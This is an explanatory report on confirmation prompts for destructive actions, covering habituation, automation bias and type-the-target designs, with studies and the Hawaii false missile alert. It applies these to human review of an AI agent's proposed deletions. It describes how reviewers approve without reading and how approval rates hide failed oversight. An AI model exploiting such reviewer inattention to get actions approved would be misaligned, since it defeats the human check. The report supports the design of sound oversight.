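# Confirmation prompts and automation bias in human approval of destructive automated actions

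## What a confirmation prompt has to achieve

A confirmation prompt is a request for a person's approval that software shows before it runs a proposed action. Most computer users know it as the "Are you sure?" box that appears when they delete a file or close a document without saving. The stakes are higher for people who manage databases, code repositories and cloud storage, because many of their commands are destructive actions, which delete, overwrite or shut down something and are hard or impossible to reverse. Some prompts need one click. Others have confirmation friction, which is time or effort that a designer deliberately adds to approving, such as a delay before the button works or a word the person must type.

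For most of the history of confirmation prompts, the person who answered the prompt had also given the command. An AI agent, which can run commands and use other tools on a person's behalf, can now prepare a deletion and leave the person only to approve it. The prompt then has to protect people from the agent's errors as well as their own.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose a team that runs an online shop asks an agent to clean up old test data. The team's cloud account has two volumes, which are virtual disks rented from a cloud provider. The volume "orders-prod" holds the live customer orders ("prod" is short for production, the system that real customers use), and "orders-prod-test" holds a copy for trying out changes. The team wants to delete the copy, but the agent proposes to delete "orders-prod". The deletion needs approval from someone on the team.

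When the agent proposes a command, no data has changed yet. The command specifies an action (delete) and a target (orders-prod), and the software around the agent holds it back. The software's designer decides what the person sees, which may include the raw command, a plain sentence naming the volume, the volume's size or the time of its last change, and the agent's own account of what it is doing. Because the agent has confused the live volume with the test volume, its account may well say that it is removing the test volume, and that reassuring description will appear right above the live volume's name.

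If the person approves, the software passes the command to the cloud provider, whose systems execute it as written. Those systems have no record of what the team meant, and "orders-prod" is a valid name, so the deletion succeeds without an error message. The orders are then lost unless the team has a backup somewhere else. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman complains that a product will carry out any request that fits the format of a command, however dangerous.

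So the prompt can help only between the time it appears and the time the person approves it, and the only reliable sign of trouble then is a name that lacks "-test". For the prompt to save the volume, the person has to read the name field, recognise that the name is wrong, and refuse.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A new member of the team may read "orders-prod" letter by letter and approve anyway, because nobody has told her what the two volumes contain. According to Microsoft's design guidance, a confirmation has value only if users understand the reason not to proceed. Its example is a document with unsaved changes, where the reason is obvious. The reason is not obvious with the volume, because the prompt shows the agent's choice and the person has to remember which volume was the right one.

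A person who recognizes a problem may still fail to refuse the action. Someone who finds the name odd may assume the agent has a reason for it, or may approve anyway because they are an hour behind and a colleague is waiting. Norman describes the pressure in many workplaces to push ahead even when an outside observer would call it dangerous, and adds that in many industries the work would never get done if operators obeyed every procedure.

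The three conditions multiply:

catch rate = P(reads) × P(recognises, given reading) × P(refuses, given recognition)

The catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer refuses. If, to use invented figures, reviewers read the target's name half the time, recognise a wrong name in 80% of the cases where they read it, and refuse in 95% of the cases where they recognise it, multiplying these rates gives a catch rate of 38%. (This leaves out refusals by people who happen to press "cancel" without reading anything.) Refusing every time they recognised a wrong name would raise the catch rate only to 40%, whereas reading the name 90% of the time would raise it to 68%. A type-the-target prompt, which the person can approve only by typing the name of the specific thing at stake, is meant to increase reading and may not improve recognition.

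### Slips and mistakes

Whether a prompt can catch an error depends on how the error arose. Norman and the British psychologist James Reason divided human error into two main kinds: slips, in which a person has the right intention but carries out the wrong action, and mistakes, in which the person does what they intended but the intention was wrong.

Reason reaches the same division in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. He asks whether the person intended to act at all and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If they did but still missed their goal, the plan was probably inadequate, and the error is a mistake.

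A deletion can go wrong through a slip or a mistake. An engineer who wants to delete the volume "orders-prod-test" makes a slip by clicking the row above it and deleting "orders-prod". Another engineer makes a mistake by deliberately deleting "orders-prod", believing it is a leftover because the shop moved its live orders to a new database last month. In fact, the move never finished.

The two volume names are easy to confuse because the longer one begins with the whole of the shorter one, and a real cloud account may list dozens of such names. Norman describes a "description-similarity slip", in which someone performs the correct action on the wrong object because their mental description of the target was too vague to distinguish it from similar objects. He argues that this error is more likely when the objects have more in common and when more of them are present at once.

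Skilled people are more prone to slips than novices, because slips come from doing well-practised things without conscious attention, and novices still have to watch what they do. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, a set of course notes on interface design, puts the chance of error at any one step of a learned procedure at typically 1 to 5%. The notes also give a figure of 60% for the share of all errors that are slips or lapses, but they name no source for it and say it depends heavily on context, so it is best taken as a rough indication that slips are common.

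Reason (1995) writes in *Understanding adverse events* that different types of error have different mechanisms and call for different methods of managing the risk. Norman illustrates what this means for confirmation prompts with two examples from his own computer, where he may have forty windows open.

In one case, he means to type a capital W but presses Command instead of Shift. Command-W is his computer's shortcut for closing the window, so a box appears asking about closing. He was expecting a letter, so the box startles him, and he cancels. In the other case, he wants to close a window of temporary notes he has been looking at, but a different window is active, so the close command applies to that one. The same sort of box appears. He was expecting it, so he does not read it, chooses not to save, and loses work that he wanted.

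Norman concludes that confirmations help with slips and are "surprisingly ineffective against mistakes". His second case doesn't fit that division neatly, as he admits, because issuing the command with the wrong window active was a slip of memory, and the mistake was accepting the confirmation without reading it. His cases are also anecdotes, with no count of how often people cancel in either situation. The mechanism is still plausible, but it depends more on surprise than on whether the error is called a slip or a mistake. People read a prompt they didn't expect, but answer an expected one without reading it.

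The agent's proposal to delete "orders-prod" falls on the wrong side of that line. The person has not pressed a wrong key, and nothing about the prompt startles her. She asked for a clean-up of test data, which involves deletions, so she expects to be asked to approve one. Her approval is by definition a slip, because her intention is sound and the approval contradicts it. But she was expecting the prompt, which is also what made Norman's second box useless.

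### Confirming the action, overlooking the object

Norman retells a standard joke about confirmation prompts. A user tells the computer to delete "my most important file". The computer prompts the user to confirm the deletion, and the user answers yes. A second prompt checks that the user is certain, and the user answers with an emphatic yes. When a message reports that "my most favorite file" has been deleted, the user curses.

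Norman argues that the user attends to the action and neglects its object. The user has already decided to delete something but has given no thought to which file will be deleted, so asking again whether to delete can only produce another yes. Norman therefore suggests displaying both the action and the object prominently, and changing the object's appearance, for example by making it larger or giving it another colour.

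Taken literally, the joke has another fault. The name in the question differs from the name in the final message, so even a user who checked the question word by word would have approved. A prompt about the volume has to take the name it displays from the command that will run. If the name comes from the agent's description of the command, a user who reads carefully may only confirm the agent's mistaken belief.

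People can look at the right name and still misread it. Reason notes that people's perception becomes less precise in familiar, well-practised tasks, and they sometimes accept "a crude match to what is expected". He writes that train drivers have occasionally perceived a red signal as green because they were used to a green one at that spot. The string "orders-prod" is much closer than a crude match for someone expecting "orders-prod-test". Reason also lists hurry, preoccupation and not expecting a problem in that location among the conditions under which people miss a fault altogether.

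### Habituation and automation bias

Two processes account for much of the unread approval that follows, and it is easy to run them together.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated without consequence. Users stop noticing a box that appears at every deletion and has never yet mattered. According to the MIT notes, expert users come to treat the box as part of the procedure, so they delete something by pressing "Delete" and then "OK" without reading or thinking in between.

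Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. People may do this even when information that contradicts the output is in plain view.

Habituation comes from repetition and can develop even when a prompt recommends nothing, whereas automation bias comes from relying on the machine and can affect a reviewer the first time she sees a prompt. In the "orders-prod" case, a habituated reviewer has approved forty harmless deletions this week and presses the key before reading the name. A reviewer with automation bias may never have seen the prompt before, but the agent has done good work all morning and its explanation sounds sensible, so she trusts its choice of volume instead of checking it herself. The log records the same click in both cases.

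Habituation and automation bias may need different remedies, however. Showing the prompt less often should slow habituation, but by itself it does not make a person doubt a machine she trusts. Automation bias can also affect someone who has read the prompt. She may notice that the name is strange and still decide that the agent must know better.

### Approval rate and catch rate

A team that wants to know whether its prompts work can usually get one number easily, the approval rate, because any log of clicks is enough to calculate it. The approval rate is the share of all prompts that people approve, whether the actions are safe or harmful. The team can learn very little from it alone about whether the prompts work.

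Suppose an agent produces 1,000 confirmation prompts, 5 of them for harmful actions. A reviewer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%. A perfect reviewer refuses only the 5 harmful actions and has an approval rate of 99.5%, just half a percentage point lower. A reviewer who approves all the harmful actions and refuses 5 safe ones also has a rate of 99.5%. The rates match because a false rejection, which is a refusal of an action that was safe and wanted, lowers the approval rate as much as the refusal of a harmful action does.

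| What the reviewer refuses | Approval rate | Catch rate | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| The 5 harmful actions | 99.5% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 safe actions | 99.5% | 0% | 5 |
| 4 harmful and 16 safe actions | 98% | 80% | 16 |
| 20 safe actions | 98% | 0% | 20 |

High approval rates, such as those agent developers have measured among their users, can therefore result from careful review of a reliable agent or from no review at all. A low rate is also ambiguous. The reviewer may be vigilant, the agent may propose many nonsensical actions, or the reviewer may find the prompts confusing and refuse whenever in doubt.

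The catch rate does separate these cases, but it is much harder to measure. Somebody has to know which proposals were harmful, and a team may discover that a reviewer approved a harmful one only when data turns out to be missing. Harmful proposals are also rare. If a sample contains only 5, one extra catch moves the rate by 20 percentage points, and if one proposal in 200 is harmful, a team needs about 20,000 prompts to gather 100 harmful ones. An experimenter can avoid the wait by planting harmful proposals, but if these appear often, participants begin to expect them, whereas a reviewer at work, for whom 199 prompts in 200 are fine, has good reason not to.

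## How typing the target works and which errors it can catch

A person can click "OK" without reading the name above the button. To get past a type-the-target prompt, they have to enter the name, and how well the prompt protects them depends mostly on where they get it.

### What the software compares

Suppose an engineer at the online shop picks a volume from a list and presses "Delete". The software takes the volume's name, "orders-prod", from the pending command and displays it above an empty text field and an inactive approve button. After each keystroke, it compares the text in the field with the name in the command. When the two match, the button becomes active, and clicking it runs the deletion.

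The software has no record of what the engineer wanted, so the comparison can expose a wrong target only if she types the name she intended. Say she wanted to delete the test copy but clicked the row above it. If she types the name she has in mind, "orders-prod-test", the strings differ and the button ends up grey. If she copies the name on the screen, they match. She may still notice the missing "-test" as she types, but she would then have caught the error by reading, without help from the comparison. When an agent has picked the volume, she may have no name of her own in mind, in which case she can only copy the one on the screen.

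Comparing the text after every keystroke can also fail with names like these. When someone typing "orders-prod-test" reaches "orders-prod", the button becomes active, then goes grey again if they keep typing. Someone watching the button instead of the text may stop typing and click it. Software can avoid this by waiting for the Enter key before comparing.

### Asking for a name without showing it

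The molly-guard package is for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that runs on many servers. According to Debian's *molly-guard* package description, it overrides the shutdown and restart commands with a script that runs its own checks first. It is meant for people who control servers over SSH, an encrypted connection for typing commands into a distant machine. An administrator may have several SSH windows open at once, and they look much alike.

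*Molly-Guard* (2025), a practitioner's blog post, recounts the typical accident. The writer meant to power off a virtual machine, ran the command on the main Ubuntu server instead, and installed molly-guard afterwards. The only error was in the target, since both the plan and the command were right.

An early version of the script behind the prompt, krafft's *30-ask-hostname*, looks up the machine's hostname but does not display it. It asks the user to type the hostname, waits for Enter, and lets the shutdown proceed only if the two strings are identical. On any other entry, or if the user presses Ctrl-C, it cancels and prints a line such as "Good thing I asked; I won't poweroff brick2", so the machine's real name appears only after the cancellation. Because the script doesn't show the name beforehand, the user will most readily rely on their own belief about which machine the window controls,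 which is the belief that needs checking.

The script also doesn't prompt someone working at the machine's own keyboard, unless an administrator has set it to ask every time. So a person who thinks they are restarting the laptop in front of them, but is connected to a remote machine, gets an unexpected question. The same kind of surprise made Norman cancel after he accidentally pressed Command-W.

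Many systems print the hostname at the start of every command line, so a user can copy it from there rather than recalling it. A server's hostname also rarely changes, so for someone who looks after a single server, molly-guard works as a fixed-word prompt. Ubuntu's *molly-guard* manual page lists some combinations of remote tools that leave a session unguarded. Krafft, who wrote the manual, expects the hostname question to be "sufficient to prevent the user from doing something by accident", but he offers no measurements.

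### Copying a name from the screen

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories, each of which holds a project's files and their history. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, the owner opens the repository's settings, scrolls down to the "Danger Zone" and clicks a delete button. They then click once to state that they want to delete the repository and again to state that they have read and understood the effects. Finally, they type the repository's name, which GitHub describes as a way to verify that they are deleting the correct repository. Linux Handbook, a tutorial site, instead says that the typing gives people some time to think. A ten-second delay would also do that, but it would not check the name.

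Linux Handbook adds that the string includes both the owner's username and the repository's name. The username matters because programmers often make personal copies of a repository, known as forks, which usually keep the original's name. For example, an engineer named Maria might want to delete her fork "maria/shop" but have the company's "acme/shop" open. If she had to type only "shop", her entry would match the wrong repository. Because she also has to type the username, the prompt will reject her entry if she types "maria/shop", the name she has in mind. But the full string is on the screen, and if she copies it, which takes less effort than remembering it, the prompt won't catch her mistake.

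The field also does not accept pasting, according to Linux Handbook, though GitHub's own instructions don't mention this. Pasting would let a user enter the name without reading it. If pasting is blocked, the user has to type each character, unless they install a browser script such as NullDev's *GitHub Repo Delete Name Copy* (2023), which fills in the name automatically.

A ban on pasting can also hinder a good check. An engineer who pastes the name from a written work order is comparing the command with a source outside the prompt, which is a better check than retyping what the prompt displays.

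### Typing the same word every time

Cloudscape's *Delete with additional confirmation* (2020), a guideline in the design system of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), has the user type the word "confirm" by default, in capitals or not, rather than the target's name. The prompt displays the target's name or identifier in bold and describes the consequences of deleting it. The stated aim is to add friction, and the guideline reserves the design for severe deletions, such as those that could break running systems. A companion guideline, Cloudscape's *Delete with simple confirmation* (2021), describes nearly the same dialog without the text field, for deletions that don't affect other infrastructure.

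A prompt that asks for the word "confirm" accepts it whether the target is "orders-prod" or "orders-prod-test". Typing the word adds protection only by slowing the person down, which may lead them to look at the name in bold.

Asking users to type a fixed word instead of the target's name loses little when the name is a random identifier. In Cloudscape's example, the target is an instance (a rented virtual machine) with the identifier CMRVMLFVHDVHU0. Hardly anyone starts a deletion with that string in mind, so users would just be copying it, and a wrong identifier would pass the check as easily as the right one. Cloudscape does not give this as its reason for using a fixed word. If the name is readable, though, a fixed word removes the only check that can work when the user isn't paying attention.

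A fixed word that names the action can also catch errors that a typed name cannot. In one prompt in *Decision Dialogs*, a guideline from the database company Couchbase, the user types "delete" to remove an API key, a credential that programs use to access a service. Salon's *Undo me!* (2000) describes an accident that such a prompt might have prevented. The writer was taking the minutes of a board meeting on a Palm Pilot, a handheld computer, when a board member asked for a copy by wireless beam. The writer chose "Delete Memo" instead of "Beam Memo", misread the confirmation box as a question about beaming, clicked "OK" and lost the minutes. Typing the memo's name would not have exposed the mistake, because the writer had selected the right memo. Typing "delete" might have, because it is hard to type that word while thinking about sending a copy, whereas "confirm" or "yes" fits either command.

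Some commands have many targets. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for creating and removing cloud infrastructure from a written description, lists what it will remove before removing anything. In HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, the list ends with a count of 15 resources to destroy, and one "yes" approves all of them. In another HashiCorp example, the same "yes" approves two. Typing 15 names would be tedious, and a person copying out that many is unlikely to consider each one. A designer could instead have the user type the name of the environment that contains all the resources. That could stop someone who meant to run the command against the test environment but ran it against the live one, but it would not catch a single wrong item in an otherwise correct list.

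| Design | What the user types | Readiest source of the string | What the typing makes the user process | Slip that the entry itself can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| molly-guard | The machine's hostname | Memory, or the command line if it includes the name | Which machine this window controls | Wrong machine |
| GitHub | The repository's name | The screen | The spelling of the target's name | Wrong repository, if the user types from memory |
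| Cloudscape default | "confirm" | The screen | That the software requires approval | None |
| Couchbase | "delete" | The screen | The action | Wrong action |
| Terraform | "yes" | The screen | That the software requires approval | None |

None of these entries exposes a mistake. An engineer who wrongly believes that "orders-prod" is left over from last month's move will type its name correctly from memory, and the button will become active.

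### The Hawaii missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. A warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had sent the alert during a drill, after a confirmation prompt. The alert was as hard to take back as a deletion, because cancelling it did not remove the messages already on people's screens, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels.

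*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, by Hawaii's investigator (Oliveira, 2018), describes a drop-down menu that contained both "Test missile alert", which went only to the agency, and "Missile alert", which went to the public. The officer selected "Missile alert" and clicked "yes" when the software asked for confirmation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates alerting in the United States, ran its own inquiry. Wiley (2018) told its commissioners in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* that the prompt read "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?". The prompt used the same wording for tests and live alerts and gave no further chance to review the message.

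On these facts alone, the alert looks like a slip. An officer who wanted the test could have picked the neighbouring item and then clicked "yes" on a prompt that didn't show the difference. The agency had run the missile checklist 26 times, so the steps were familiar. A better prompt would have had a fair chance of catching this kind of slip. Oliveira recommended that the confirmation name what the officer is about to send, a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". Having to type those words might have stopped someone who believed he was sending a test.

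By the officer's own account, the error was a mistake. The supervisor who started the drill played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". In a written statement, the officer said he heard that sentence but not the word "exercise", and believed the threat was real. If so, a prompt that named a real-world missile alert would have described what he wanted to send, and he would have typed the words correctly and probably fast.

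The officer's account is open to doubt, since a misheard recording may be easier to admit than a careless click. He also refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley declined to vouch for his statement, though he pointed out that the officer had correctly recalled the words "this is not a drill". Oliveira found that everyone else on the shift had clearly heard "exercise", and quoted colleagues who recalled the officer confusing drills with real events at least twice before. The officer told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that he had been "100 percent sure". The FCC's final report accepted his account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The evidence favours a mistake, although most of it rests on one man's word about what he was thinking.

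In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified for the FCC that sign-off by a second warning officer would have prevented the alert, because the officer who sent it was the only one who thought the threat was real. If he had been asked to retype the target, he would have acted on the same false belief, which a colleague would not have shared. Oliveira likewise recommended a two-person procedure with a supervisor's password, and the agency began requiring two officers for every alert and every test.

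### Where the attention goes

Two designers have doubted that typing helps even against slips. Jef Raskin, who created Apple's Macintosh project, based his argument in *The Humane Interface* (2000) on the "locus of attention", the one thing a person is consciously attending to at a time. Brown University's course notes on the book compare this attention to a spotlight. A user who answers "yes" out of habit is attending to something else.

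Raskin wrote that measures to prevent the habit, such as requiring a different response each time, "create a new locus of attention", and that the user may then forget to think about whether the original command was correct. He added that sentence to his book in a list of corrections in May 2000.

His son, the interface designer Aza Raskin, applied the argument to typed names in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (A List Apart, 2007). His example is the online game Guild Wars, where a player deletes a character by clicking "delete" and then typing the character's name. He objects that the typing makes players concentrate on an unfamiliar task instead of on whether they want to throw their work away. He also finds it annoying and slower than an ordinary warning, but concedes that this matters little for something as rare as deleting a character. Because of the attention problem, he concludes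 that such a warning is "little better than a normal warning". Both Raskins would rather let people undo the deletion.

The father's argument is about prompts that vary the required response to prevent a habit. If the software asks for the fifth word of a sentence, finding that unrelated word draws the user's attention away from the file. Typing a character's name is different because the name is what the player should be checking. If a player clicks the wrong character and then types the intended character's name from memory, the names won't match, even if the player hasn't stopped to think.

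Aza Raskin's argument is stronger for the player who deletes the intended character and later regrets it, because typing a name gives nobody a reason to reconsider. He may also be right about players who copy the name from the screen, since they can do it letter by letter without thinking about which character it belongs to.

He gives no data for the claim that typing crowds out the decision, but an experiment can test it. Participants would delete volumes as a routine task, and on a few occasions the software would put the wrong volume in the prompt. Some participants would click to approve, some would type "confirm", some would type the displayed name, and others would wait for as long as the typing takes. If typing displaces thought, those who type the name should refuse the wrong deletion about as often as those who click. If they refuse it more often than both those who wait and those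 who type "confirm", the name itself is helping and the delay cannot explain the result. The experimenters could also ask each participant who approved a wrong deletion which volume the prompt had named, since some will have copied the name correctly without knowing that it was the wrong one. Later experiments on retyping bear on parts of this comparison.

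## Why people stop reading repeated prompts

Jef Raskin assumed that a user who answers "yes" out of habit is paying attention to something else. Researchers have since measured this inattention with brain scanners and eye trackers, and have tracked its effects for weeks on people's own phones. Most of them studied security warnings, such as a browser's notice that a website may be dangerous, rather than deletion prompts. The two are similar in that a box interrupts a task, one button lets the task continue, and pressing it usually does no visible harm.

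### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning and occurs even in single-celled organisms. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a theory from 1970. A person forms a mental model of a warning on first seeing it, then automatically compares each later sighting with that model. If the two match, the response weakens, and the person relies on memory instead of looking closely. If they differ, the person pays attention again, which psychologists call sensitization.

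The researchers attribute habituation to the way the nervous system works, not to carelessness, because nobody decides to habituate. The theory also suggests why a wrong name is easy to miss. An engineer who deletes volumes all week will have a mental model of the confirmation box, including its heading and buttons. A prompt for "orders-prod" differs from that model by only a few characters.

In 2018 the same group published two experiments that followed habituation over time. In the first, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 15 people lie in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Participants saw 260 images a day for three seconds each. These included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day, and the other 100 images showed ordinary software. Participants rated the severity of each warning while functional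 magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recorded their brain activity and an eye tracker counted fixations, the brief stops the eyes make as they move over an image.

The average number of eye fixations per warning fell by about a fifth, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas also declined with repetition. In their earlier report on the same experiment, Vance and colleagues describe a steep drop by the second viewing. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers compared responses to the repeated images with responses to 20 new images mixed in each day.

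Even after a drop of a fifth, the participants were far from ignoring the warnings. On the fifth day they still looked at each warning for 2.1 of its three seconds, compared with 2.3 on the first. But they had little else to look at, had to give a rating, and couldn't dismiss the warnings, whereas a person at work can do so with a click.

### Recovery after a pause

Habituation partly wears off when people go without seeing the warning. Within a day, participants in the scanner lost about 0.25 fixations with each repetition, or 0.76 between the first and fourth viewings. From the last viewing on one day to the first on the next, they regained 0.37 fixations on average, roughly half of what they had lost during the day.

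It is less clear whether recovery weakens over the days. The eye-tracking data suggest that it does. The statistical test on the brain data showed no such trend, although recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day.

This means the spacing of confirmation prompts matters as well as their number. Ten deletion prompts in one afternoon should dull attention more than ten spread over ten weeks. An agent that asks for approval every few minutes leaves almost no time for attention to recover.

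### How approval becomes a movement

As a prompt repeats, people look at it less and also learn a habitual response to it. With enough repetition in a stable setting, a cue such as the prompt appearing can trigger that response without a new decision. Psychologists place this kind of learning in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues measured how quickly such habits form and what happens when the interface changes. In the laboratory, 19 people saw a picture on each trial and pressed the left or right arrow key to show which side of the screen had its correct name. For the first 80 trials, the correct side varied at random. For the next 80, each picture's name stayed on one side, so participants could learn to respond to the picture without reading. Then the side varied again.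 Nobody told the participants about either change.

In the phone version, a dialog box interrupted people while they used their own Android phones. They had to tap the picture that the text named. The researchers analysed data from 12 of the 18 participants, who answered about five boxes a day. Each phase lasted at least 22 days.

| Phase | Lab: response time | Lab: correct | Phone: response time | Phone: correct |
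|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions vary | 1,158 ms | 93.8% | 2,488 ms | 96.3% |
| Positions stay fixed | 722 ms | 97.6% | 2,105 ms | 96.7% |
| Positions vary again | 1,184 ms | 92.4% | 2,409 ms | 96.0% |

Practice alone can't explain the faster responses, because people slowed down again as soon as the positions varied. The small differences in accuracy on the phones were not statistically significant.

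Both tasks still required some attention, because participants had to recognise the picture before choosing. A confirmation prompt requires less. "Approve" is nearly always the right answer and the button is always in the same place, so seeing the box is enough to trigger the response. The layout is the same when the target is wrong, so nothing slows the habitual response.

Garaialde and colleagues suggest using response times to detect when people are answering important alerts mindlessly. A team could do this from its logs, but a reviewer who knows the layout can also find the name faster. A fast response is therefore good evidence that the reviewer didn't read the name only if there wasn't enough time to read it.

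### From fewer glances to fewer refusals

Paying less attention to a warning does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, because a person may recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still refuse. The second experiment by Vance and colleagues tested whether people still refuse when a warning has become familiar.

Researchers built an app store for Android phones and presented it to 102 students as someone else's work. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to install and rank three apps. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these four permissions before they started, and they knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many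 dangerous apps.

Students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, and over a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. The group that always saw the same design refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% by the end. The students had shown in the quiz that they knew what to refuse, so the rate most likely fell because they stopped reading the list of permissions.

The decline was gradual. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of refusal by a little under 3%:

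odds of refusal after n warnings ≈ starting odds × e^(−0.027n)

A refusal rate of 87% corresponds to odds of about 6.7 to 1. The average student saw 71 warnings. After that many, the formula gives odds of about 1 to 1, or a refusal rate of 50%, close to the 55% the researchers observed. The formula leaves out the model's other terms, including recovery. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal, although that estimate is statistically weak.

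### Warnings that change their appearance

If habituation depends on a match with memory, it should be slower for a warning that keeps changing its appearance, which Vance and colleagues call a polymorphic warning. In the scanner, half of the 40 warnings changed between viewings, appearing with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Within a day, people's fixations on these warnings declined about 35% more slowly than on the unchanging ones. Across the week, the difference was about 20%.

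The effect on decisions was larger. The second group in the app-store experiment saw 16 designs over the three weeks, half of them animated, with a new set of four every four days. Its refusal rate also started at 87% but fell only to 76%, 21 percentage points above that of the group with the fixed design.

Vance and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation for the decline. No student suffered any harm from installing a risky app, so some may have read the warning and decided it was a false alarm. But that was true of both groups, and a new background colour doesn't make a threat more believable, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence that attention matters. The remaining drop from 87% to 76% could come from inattention or disbelief.

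The results may make real prompts look more effective than they are. Forbidden permissions appeared in more than one warning in three, which gave students a regular reason to look, and harmful deletions are much rarer. Changing the design also slows people down if it moves the buttons, as the habit experiments found. And a jiggling box draws attention to the box itself, when people approving a deletion need to look at the name of what will be deleted.

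### What a visible loss changes

Adding a consequence should weaken habituation. In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues first repeated an experiment by the computer scientist Cristian Bravo-Lillo and his colleagues. Online workers dismissed a series of pop-up boxes by clicking "Yes". After one, three or twenty boxes, a line in the box changed to an instruction to click "No". The researchers measured how many workers clicked "No" the first time this instruction appeared.

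With a plain box that required no typing or other extra step, 28 of 99 people followed the instruction to click "No" after one earlier box, compared with 23 of 104 after three and 14 of 94 after twenty. The median time spent on the last routine box fell from 9.3 seconds to 2.0. Repetition clearly made people more likely to miss the instruction, but more than 70% missed it after only one earlier box. Years of dismissing other boxes may have contributed, as may the task itself, which was to dismiss as many boxes as possible.

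Busse and colleagues then ran a new version with 1,236 participants. Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly opened, but lost their whole bonus if they opened one from an unknown sender. Seeing 20 routine boxes instead of one raised the share of wrong acceptances by 16 percentage points. Compared with no reward, the smaller reward lowered that share by 12 points and the larger one by 14, so the risk of losing at most 50 cents offset most of the effect of repetition.

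These participants could see the loss as soon as they clicked. Someone who approves the deletion of "orders-prod" may not learn of the loss until the next morning, and most reviewers will never have made such an error. Fear of a loss therefore probably affects reviewers less than it affected the participants.

### Carry-over from harmless notifications

A person can be habituated to a prompt they have never seen, because habituation to one stimulus can carry over to others that resemble it. Biologists call this generalization. Prompts in different programs are likely to resemble each other because software companies give developers standard dialog boxes to keep programs consistent.

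In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this online with 600 people. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, believing that the pictures came from live websites. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". Half of the participants got a security warning after the first picture, before seeing any score boxes, and the other half got it after the fifteenth, after dismissing 14.

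The researchers used four warnings from the Firefox browser, only two of which looked much like the score box. The percentages below follow from the odds in the researchers' statistical model.

| Warning | Looks like the score box? | Clicked through at picture 1 | Clicked through at picture 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Yes, most of all | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% |
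| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

The increase for the location warning has the strongest statistical support. The increase for the add-on only just reaches significance on a one-sided test, and the drop for the spreadsheet is small enough to be due to chance. To check for fatigue, the researchers showed other participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People dismissed the duck about as quickly after 14 score boxes as after none, so they had not simply become tired or hasty.

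The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of appearance. The four warnings differ in their requests as well as their appearance, and the researchers note that an offer to save a program file is out of place in a picture-sorting task. In the reaction-time data, they count the program-file warning as unaffected, but by their own figures people answered it faster at picture 15 (p = 0.021).

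Amazon's dialogs for minor and severe deletions look alike apart from the text field in the severe one. If habituation carries over as it did for the location warning, each minor deletion people confirm makes them less likely to read the dialog for a severe one. The text field stops them from clicking straight through, but it doesn't make the name above it look new.

### Refusals outside the laboratory

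An early field experiment found a similar carry-over among ordinary users. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it. Polite wording and button labels that presented the choice as voluntary made users less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept. The experiment directly supports the effect of appearance, but the role of training is an inference because the training happened outside the experiment.

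Browser data suggest that people don't ignore all warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data that Firefox and Chrome collected from their users to observe more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (fraudulent sites that imitate real ones), and a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't establish a trusted encrypted connection, and 70% of Chrome's.

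Most people turned back from most malware and phishing warnings. The data record what users did but not whether they read the text, and some probably left because the page looked alarming. Leaving a website without reading the warning is often fine, since the user loses little and another site may do just as well. But a reviewer who refuses a deletion without reading the prompt may block work that somebody needs.

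These data also showed signs of habituation. Vance and colleagues point out that the most common SSL error had the lowest refusal rate and the fastest responses, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of warning fatigue. It could also mean that people had learned that this error was usually a false alarm. They would then have had a reason to ignore it, but they would ignore a genuine attack in the same way.

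These browser figures are now out of date. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to visually favour the safe choice, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Such a design can work even if nobody reads more, because people who click the most prominent button will now click the safe one. Deletion prompts could do the same by making "cancel" the prominent button, but people would then reject more deletions that they should approve.

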